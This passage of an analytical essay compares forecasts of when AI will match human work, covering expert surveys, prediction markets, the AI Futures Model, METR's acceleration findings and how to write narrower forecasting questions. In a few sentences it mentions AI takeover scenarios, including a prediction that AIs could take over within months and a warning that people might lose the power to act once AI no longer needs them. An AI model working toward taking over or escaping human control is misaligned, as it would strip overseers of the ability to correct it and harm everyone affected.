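Forecasts of distant dates also change much more in response to news than forecasts of near ones. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, in both 2022 and 2023. The median date for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. A few months of impressive products seem to have changed respondents' general sense of how fast AI was progressing, and their distant forecasts may have been based on little else.

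The latest answers are also nearly two years old. None of the respondents had seen GPT-5 or any later model, so a survey taken now might well give earlier dates.

### Two ways of asking about time

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the chance that something will be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). It asks the other half for the number of years until that chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing).

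People with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast whether they were asked how likely HLMI is by a given year (fixed-years framing) or in what year it reaches a given probability (fixed-probabilities framing). But in the 2023 survey, answers to the fixed-years framing implied a date of 2057, while answers to the fixed-probabilities framing gave 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. The 17-year difference between them is larger than the change in the HLMI date from 2016 to 2023.

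The fixed-years framing also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. This may be because offering a 50-year period makes half a century seem a reasonable time to wait, or because asking for a number of years pushes people towards short, round answers. Nobody knows which framing shows what respondents really believe.

The framing alone cannot explain the change between 2022 and 2023, because even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

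Grace and colleagues also used a third method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years they gave when asked directly about HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation. This method doesn't account for progress speeding up, and it doesn't cover areas of work that AI researchers don't study.

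### Why are the two answers 56 years apart?

In all four surveys, the forecast date for full automation is more than fifty years after the one for HLMI. Yet full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI or earlier, because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether respondents really expect to have AI that can do everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". In the same survey, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. At ten times the present pace, 56 years would bring 560 years of progress, so anyone who accepts the argument can hardly expect some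 jobs to remain unautomated for that long.

Respondents may never have had a chance to notice the conflict between the HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) and full automation forecasts, because AI Impacts sends most questions to random subsets of people. In 2023 it got 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on full automation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to several differences between the questions.

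Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Without that assumption, a respondent might allow for a war or a collapse that stopped AI research, but the risk would have to be very large to explain the gap between the answers. Suppose she is 90% sure of HLMI by 2116 if science continues. To give it only even odds without that assumption, she would have to think there was a 44% chance of a disruption that prevented it.

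The word "task" may make respondents think of the well-defined problems that AI researchers use as benchmarks, whereas "occupation" suggests everything a nurse does in a week. "Occupation" may also make them think about hiring, unions and licences, although both questions told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If so, many of them didn't follow the instructions.

Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and date that too. So they had already written down a late date when they were asked about full automation, which can't come before the last job is automated. People who got the HLMI question didn't answer these job questions first.

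The order of the questions seems the most convincing of these explanations, because a forecast for all jobs depends on whichever job comes last. If so, 2098 is the more careful answer to a question about all work, and many people who said 2042 may have been picturing most work. But respondents may also have chosen the last job for the wrong reason. Someone who named "priest" was probably thinking of the advantage of being human, which the survey told respondents to ignore.

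AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of the people who get the HLMI question to name and date the hardest task first. If their HLMI dates were decades later than the other half's, the preparation would explain much of the gap. If the two groups gave similar dates, the wording would be the more likely cause.

### How solid is 2098?

The date for full automation is less precise than it looks, even if full automation is the better question. The longest period in the fixed-years framing is usually 50 years, so any median date beyond that comes from extending a curve past the respondent's last answer. That date depends on which curve the analyst chooses.

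For example, suppose someone gives full automation a 5% chance within 20 years and a 20% chance within 50. A Weibull curve and a lognormal curve, both standard choices, can each fit those two answers exactly. The Weibull curve reaches 50% after about 101 years and the lognormal curve after about 131, so the choice of curve alone can shift this person's 50% date by about 30 years.

Adamczewski identifies two steps that depend on the analyst's judgement, fitting these curves and combining them. The second step also affects the date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in 2016 put full automation 100 years away. That would be 2116, but the combined curve gives 2136.

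The split that Adamczewski found between near-certain and near-zero answers also makes the combined date unstable. If 48% of respondents were sure it would happen by 2080 and 52% were sure it would take several centuries, the combined curve would reach 48% by 2080 and stay there for hundreds of years. If 3% of respondents then switched from the later date to the earlier one, the median would jump to 2080 or earlier. So the fall from 2116 to 2098 could reflect a fairly small change in opinion, or a slightly different mix of people.

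AI Impacts' headline HLMI dates leave out the answers about full automation. When it announced the 2022 results, AI Impacts described this omission as a source of bias, because the full automation dates had been much later in the 2016 survey. Anyone who quotes 2042 on its own also leaves those answers out.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, the general public and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests).

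The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These overall figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

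Outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation is a demanding standard. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives a different one, beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it isn't entirely clear what the dates mean.

But HLMI is harder still, because it includes physical work and has a stricter limit on cost. The panel gave a later date for the easier achievement, even though it answered more than a year after the AI Impacts survey, when AI had improved a great deal. Differences between the definitions can't explain this. Either the panel is much more cautious than the surveyed researchers, or many of those researchers weren't thinking about robots when they answered.

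The panel is also forecasting its own members' future opinions. They could take years to agree that AGI exists, or they could agree too soon because of an impressive product. In September 2026, people were already arguing about whether GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI.

The institute has misreported answers to this sort of question before. It once asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert said 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after criticism from the blogger titotal. The two figures can differ because everyone could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and also expect those people to be wrong.

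The same panel expects large effects from AI sooner than its AGI dates might suggest. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. They apparently think AI could transform society even if most of them would not call it AGI, perhaps because it would still be worse than people at some office jobs.

### What Metaculus is asking

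On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". These names sound much broader than the events being forecast.

For weakly general AI, a single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges who chat with it take it for a person;
- get at least 90% on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
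- match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all of its first level in under 100 hours of play.

To count as the first general AI system, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions, solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

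Current models would do well on the written tests, so the dates now depend mainly on the other requirements and on whether anyone runs the tests. A hobbyist could settle the question in a weekend, but it could also stay open for years because AI companies have little reason to train their best models on a forty-year-old video game.

The events in these questions will be fairly easy to verify, which is a great advantage over the surveys. But a robot that can assemble a model car at a table may be useless in an ice storm, so the 2032 date is weak evidence about the physical work that society depends on.

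Grace and colleagues cite Metaculus median dates of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. If both refer to the general AI question, its date moved eight years earlier between 2023 and 2025 and has since moved slightly later, even though AI kept improving. Some forecasters may have realised that AI would take longer to meet the question's robot requirement, or to pass its test with hostile judges, than to pass its exams.

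The Cybernews poll gives the earliest dates, but it deserves little weight. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Slightly over half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. About 6% said that superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human experts, already existed. That is only about six of the 103 respondents, but it suggests that some answered carelessly or used the terms in their own way.

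### Have earlier forecasts come true?

Hardly any forecast of human-level AI has reached its date, so the evidence on forecasters' accuracy comes from narrower predictions. AI has often improved faster than recent forecasts predicted. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software task that AI could finish with 80% reliability, on METR's measure, would take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

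The experts could have been unlucky with their timing, since a single new model can double the record. Their longer-term forecast is harder to defend. Their median date for eight-hour tasks at the same reliability was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months, METR's slower estimate of the trend, it would pass eight hours in early 2027, so the experts must have expected progress to slow sharply.

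Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey also got the order of some achievements wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. AI systems have since proved new theorems, some with computer-checked proofs. Mathematics was probably easier for AI than researchers expected because developers can check the answers automatically, as they can in programming.

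Other forecasts were too early. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks in both the 2016 survey and the later ones, and the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later. Respondents also thought surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople were further from automation than respondents had in 2016, but thought AI researchers were closer. Part of the move to later dates may be an artefact, because respondents were still asked about tasks that AI might already have mastered, and if people always say that a task is two years away, its expected date moves a year later every year.

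Forecasts of what businesses would do with AI have also predicted change too early. In McKinsey's survey, more firms expected AI to shrink their workforces within a year than later said it had. Recent evidence suggests moving forecasts of software ability earlier, but it gives no reason to do the same for forecasts of robots or job losses.

Short-range results also don't show whose long-range forecast to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 progress about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

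That result makes sense if people agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what will follow from them. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades. Another year of rising scores would fit both views, but Erdil would find it much harder to explain if robots also began to do unfamiliar repairs reliably that year.

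### Who is missing?

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. For the latest survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

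Researchers at AI companies may have different expectations from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. Company researchers have seen unreleased models, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress.

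Including more company researchers might not change the combined date much. Suppose academics on average give HLMI a 40% chance by some year and company researchers give it 80%. The combined chance is 42% if company researchers make up 5% of the sample and 48% if they make up 20%. Forecasts also differed by region in the first three surveys, where respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

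The low response rate is less worrying than it sounds. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's invitations obscure the topic, respondents are paid, and in 2023 the team looked up demographic details of people who hadn't replied. AI Impacts also notes that a similar survey by another team got a response rate of only 4%. Few respondents seem to have had a cause to promote, since only 7.6% in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, but this also means that most of the forecasts came from people who hadn't thought about the question very much.

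The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes economists and people with proven forecasting skill. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, so people who find AGI exciting or frightening are probably more likely to answer questions about it.

None of these groups was chosen for its knowledge of the jobs in question. An AI researcher may have a good idea of how quickly models are improving without knowing how a line crew finds a fault in the dark. A survey of electricians, nurses and chip technicians could be at least as useful for estimating a date that depends on the last few jobs machines become able to do. These workers could describe the parts of their work that outsiders overlook, and AI researchers could then estimate when machines could do them.

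## What dates do models and individual forecasters give?

The earliest dates come from people who model how AI speeds up AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to take over all research at a leading AI company sometime in 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Other well-known forecasters expect similar abilities in the 2030s, and some doubt that today's methods will ever produce them. Nearly all these dates are for desk work.

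### Comparing computers with the brain

Early forecasters estimated how many calculations a second the human brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec gave 2010 as the date for human-level AI, and in 1999 he changed it to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s.

A computer as powerful as the brain is little use until someone has trained an AI to run on it. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power that training would take, using the brain as a guide, and then asked when a developer could afford it. She allowed for better algorithms by counting "effective compute":

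*E* = *C* × *S*

Here *C* is the computing power used for training and *S* is the efficiency of the software. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the chips, *S* doubles. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

Later models let AI speed up its own development. Tom Davidson's model gave 2040 when he built it, but with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because chips and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed. Epoch AI's GATE applies the same idea to the whole economy. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, which raises output and gives investors a reason to buy more chips. With its median settings, GATE reaches AGI in 2034. But it assumes that a bigger training run can automate even a task that needs a better robot hand, so its date is weak evidence about physical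 work.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It estimates the effective compute that AI needs from test results instead of the brain. In its original form it works like this:

1. **Set a standard for programming.** An "automated coder" is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is Cotra's parity threshold, applied to programming. The forecaster guesses which METR time horizon would correspond to it.
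2. **Convert that horizon into effective compute.** Horizons have grown along with effective compute, so extending the trend gives the amount needed.
3. **Estimate when a company will have that much.** This depends on its chips, its staff and how fast its software improves. AI that writes code lets researchers run experiments sooner, which improves the software and brings the date forward. The gain is limited because experiments also need chips.
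4. **Add research taste.** This is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Lifland at first assumed that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one. AI that matches the top researcher is a "superhuman AI researcher". At about that point, a company would rather have only AIs than the world's best researchers without any AI.
5. **Extend the result to other fields.** "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's creators call this last conversion very rough.

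The model repeats the calculation many times with different values for each uncertain quantity, which gives a spread of dates. Forecasters then adjust the result for anything they think the model leaves out. Lifland has usually moved his dates for the automated coder later, to allow for mistakes in the model.

Steps 1 and 2 are easy to try by hand. In May 2026 the longest software task that AI could finish with 80% reliability would have taken a person about 3.1 hours. Kokotajlo's median guess is that an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, at that reliability. The number of doublings required is

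log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

If horizons double every four months, this takes 37 months, until June 2029. Other assumptions give quite different dates:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year | September 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years | January 2029 | December 2029 | September 2032 |

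Kokotajlo's forecast in April 2026 was earlier, mid-2028. His version of the model includes AI's help with research, and he assumes that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The AI Futures Project calculated that a doubling time of 4.5 months would move his date from June to October 2028.

Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo (2026) cut his estimate of it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The current horizon is also unclear. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons at 50% reliability are about 20 times longer than METR's when results are easy and inexpensive to check, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. Starting from a horizon 20 times longer would save more than four doublings, or about 17 months if each takes four months.

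### Measuring the speed-up instead

These problems led the AI Futures Project in August 2026 to prefer another measure, "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

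A third method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the numbers for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured ones that confirmed what they already believed.

One reader reasonably objected that a speed-up for programmers doesn't show when a company would be willing to do without them. If AI did 95% of coding tasks instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old pace, the work would go 20 times faster, but the company would still need its programmers if that 5% was essential. A 20-fold speed-up probably means that AI can do most of the remaining tasks at least badly, but that is a judgement about what those tasks are like.

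### Why the dates moved to 2027

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which surprised Lifland and his colleagues. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, in line with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

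The table shows the two forecasters' median dates before and after the METR report.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Just before METR's report | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

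Members of the group also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In January, Lifland's median forecast for such AI was 2035.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- **Extending the recent improvement in research taste** gives July or September 2027.
- **Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI has automated** gives late 2027.
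- **Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them** gives mid-2028.
- **Keeping only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026** gives February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives a later date.

The last method is somewhat suspect because a model that gave the actual outcome less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and discarding the runs that didn't match that outcome doesn't fix the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their work might contain errors, though probably not ones that would change the overall picture.

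All of these dates also depend on how METR measured progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3. That would be close to what the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected, since Zvi reports that he had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

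The group's dates are based on the assumption that nobody will deliberately slow AI down much, which may prove wrong. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up.

### How accurate has AI 2027 been?

The same group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate coding at the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Many readers mistook the scenario for their median forecast. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

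The group has since compared the scenario with events. If progress runs at a fraction *p* of the scenario's speed, counting from April 2025, the automated coder arrives in

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / *p*

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues put *p* at about 65%, which gives a date of late 2027. In August they raised their estimate to between 70 and 90%, and a value of 75% gives mid-2027.

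The individual results were mixed. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, China had also merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but this had not happened by then.

Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in grading. The August version dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. Second Thoughts also objected that the 65% figure relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's help with research was only 17% of the predicted level. A reply there pointed out that revenue had since passed the prediction.

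After METR's report, the group judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, although this had been one of the scenario's weakest predictions in February. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within months, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

### What other forecasters expect

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", Amodei's term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. The post credits Anthropic for making a falsifiable prediction but calls it unlikely to come true.

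OpenAI hopes to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress on deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because managers may choose a date they only hope to meet.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what AI companies had been saying. He also describes new predictions by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

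Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He used AGI to mean AI that can do any economically valuable work as well as a person, though he noted that people now usually leave physical work out of the definition.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Powerful AI | By early 2027 | Only by controlling machines through a computer |
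| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | No |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 | No |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | Usually left out |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by 2036 | Yes |

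Only the event Cotra forecasts includes all the physical work needed to keep AI running, but it leaves out nursing and growing food. The AI Futures Model's superhuman AI researcher roughly corresponds to parity in AI research, one of Cotra's six milestones, but nothing in the model corresponds to her milestone of parity in AI production.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, yet in June his median date for most office work was 2034. Co-authors can agree that a scenario is plausible and still disagree by years about when it would happen.

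The early dates are not independent. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest source of evidence. Cotra works at METR, though she didn't work on the report or see the unredacted version. She thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt for help with her post. Several forecasts of 2027 may therefore rest on the same argument and the same data, most of which Anthropic has withheld.

Forecasters on every side have something to gain. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public this month. Investors may pay more for a company that seems close to powerful AI, though seeming close could also bring regulation. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, which is easier to justify if the danger is near. METR accepts donations but no payment from AI companies, although they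 give it free use of their models. Sceptics sell newsletters, and some have companies that would benefit if language models disappointed. These interests are a reason to check everyone's arguments, but we can't use them to decide whether the forecast dates should be earlier or later.

### Does faster research keep getting faster?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose research runs at twice its old speed, and doubles its speed again each time it makes what used to be two years of progress. The first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. The total is

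1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years

after which the speed would be infinite. In reality something would run out first, but progress could be enormous before it did.

If the easy discoveries come first, so that each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, then each doubling takes a year, and research is 64 times its old speed after five years. If each doubling needs four times as much progress as the last, the doublings take one year, then two, then four, so growth is not explosive.

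Lifland's December 2025 settings fell between these last two cases. Each time software efficiency doubled, researchers needed about 24% more effort to keep improving it at the same rate, but AI's research taste improved by only 19%. With no other help, each doubling of research speed therefore took about 20% longer than the one before. The result was very uncertain, and the doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Lifland has since raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The August version of the model also accounts for the time needed to train a new AI with each improvement, which makes the fastest explosions less likely.

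A year of acceleration doesn't show which case is right, because all three begin the same way. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

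The supply of chips seems the most likely limit on how fast AI research can speed up. A thousand brilliant AI researchers sharing enough computers for ten people would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Better judgment about which experiments to run would help because they would need fewer of them, but nobody has seen how far that judgment can improve beyond that of the best humans.

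### Are today's methods enough?

Karpathy expects human-level AI to take a decade because current models lack abilities such as learning continually from experience. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence however large they become, and that AI needs to learn how the physical world behaves. He left Meta to start a company that works on this. Gary Marcus and his co-authors argue that high test scores don't establish general intelligence. Their argument would also undermine any forecasting model that extrapolates test scores to reach a date.

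In December 2025 Kokotajlo took two of these possible limits seriously: continual learning and the amount of data AI needs. But he thought AI might automate its own research without overcoming either, for example by using written records well and retraining often. The automated researchers could then look for whatever was missing. If he is right, a missing method might delay AI by only a few years, even if human researchers would have needed decades to find it.

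This reply works only if AI can do research well while it still has the weakness. Preliminary results described by the AI Futures Project suggest that Claude Opus 5 has as much research taste as human experts, but the tasks had answers that a computer can check. Discovering a new way to learn may require judgement that such tasks don't test, such as whether to persist with an idea through months of bad results. Karpathy and LeCun would have good reason to move their dates earlier if AI made such a discovery with little human help.

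### Does skill at research carry over to physical work?

The AI Futures Model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. Lifland adjusts for this by hand, because robots and AI-designed chips could speed up the later stages. The adjustment moves the forecast date of superintelligence earlier, but it doesn't give a date for machines that can repair a power grid.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the *AI 2027* scenario has most of the economy automated by about 2029, and AI able to survive without people perhaps as early as 2030. That leaves two or three years after superintelligence to build the robots, install them and learn to run the physical economy with them. This timeline is far faster than Cotra expects, and its date for self-sufficient AI is decades earlier than Lee's median of about 2076.

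Someone could accept a 2027 date for the superhuman AI researcher and still agree with Lee about power lines. Such AI researchers might quickly write better software for existing robots, which would help a lot if Cotra is right that software is the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is that robot hands wear out, they could simulate thousands of designs in a day, but they would still have to build the best ones and run them for months to find out which lasted.

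## Which narrower questions would forecasters do better to ask?

Forecasters could learn more from questions that name a sector, a standard of quality, a cost limit, the amount of human help allowed, a date and a judge. A power company can't work out when it could manage without line crews from a date for a superhuman AI researcher. A date for "all load-bearing capabilities" doesn't help much either, because people would never agree on whether that day had come. Each added detail makes a question easier to settle but leaves out something people wanted to know.

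### Rewriting the question

| What is added | The question becomes | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | When will AI match all load-bearing human capabilities? | |
| A sector | When will machines be able to repair a power network as well as people? | Chips, hospitals, courts and everything else |
| A quality bar | When will they be able to restore power as quickly as human crews, with no more injuries? | Faults in the work that appear years later |
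| A cost limit | When will they be able to do so for at most five times what the crews cost? | Machines that only a country without crews would pay for |
| A limit on human help | When will they be able to do so with at most one hour of human work per 100 repairs? | Whether machines could manage with no people at all |
| A date | Will a utility run its repairs this way for a full year by the end of 2040? | Abilities that no utility has put to use |
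| A judge | Will three independent engineers confirm that it has? | Anything the utility won't let them see |

The finished question might read: "By 31 December 2040, will machines have made all the repairs for a utility with at least 500,000 customers for twelve months, within these limits on speed, injuries, cost and human help? Three engineers, chosen in advance and with no financial ties to the utility or its suppliers, will decide."

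Forecasters can easily recover some of what a narrower question leaves out. They can ask the same question about 2030, 2035 and 2050 to show how the probability changes over time, and about chip factories and hospitals to regain some of the breadth. As long as the questions are about ability, AI can't match all the capabilities society depends on before the latest of the sector dates.

The quality bar could be the average number of minutes each customer spends without power in a year, which many utilities report. A mild winter would make the robots look better than they are, so it would be fairer to compare the utility with neighbours that had the same weather and still used human crews.

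The limit on human help covers only the repairs, so people could still make every transformer. The economist Phil Trammell told Patel that in a sense nothing has been completely automated yet, because people still do much of the work further down the supply chain. If the question counted all that work, it would be about self-sufficiency and would probably resolve much later.

Adding a date changes the question most, because a utility must now try this before the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do the work in time, a 60% chance that some utility will then use them this way, and an 80% chance that it will let the engineers in. Her forecast is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%. She should publish all three numbers, since a reader who saw only the 24% might think she doubted that the machines would be able to do the work.

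### How questions go wrong

AI companies can train their models on a test, deliberately or by accident. When MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Much of that gain was probably real, but Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions before. They also say that Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model on a public leaderboard and released a different one. A safer test uses problems that didn't exist when the developer finished the model, such as forecasting next winter's storms.

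An event can also satisfy a question's wording but not its intent. In 1984 a publisher brought out a book of mostly nonsensical prose by a program called Racter. A question about the first book written by a computer would have resolved then, decades before a computer could write a good one. A utility could also satisfy only the wording by replacing all its old equipment just before the test year, so the question should specify the network in advance.

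Even careful wording can leave room for argument. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". FutureSearch (2026), which sells AI-generated forecasts, was tracking a milestone that required the system to be "autonomous", and gave a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied it. OpenAI had already made the announcement, so the uncertainty was mostly about what "autonomous" meant. Examples of what would and wouldn't count would have helped.

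The word "all" can make a question impossible to resolve. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that putting on a concert partly means employing human performers. "Full automation of labour" might therefore never happen as worded, even if robots played just as well.

Some events also come too late to serve as warnings. By the time anyone could confirm that AI no longer needed people, people might have lost the power to do anything about it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that many of their own proposed measures have a milder form of this problem, because they record automation that has already happened.

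### Five better questions

| Question | Existing data | Who could collect more |
|---|---|---|
| How many people does it take to keep today's AI running, and how fast is the number falling? | Employment figures and tables of what industries buy from each other | Statistical agencies, economists |
| How long can a mine, chip factory or power plant run unattended? | Mostly operators' private logs | Operators, insurers, safety regulators |
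| How many general-purpose robots do paid work, and how long do they last between repairs? | Shipment estimates; repair records are mostly private | Robot makers, leasing firms, insurers |
| Can a firm run by AI operate for a year without human decisions? | Tests of single projects, not of whole firms | Universities, auditors |
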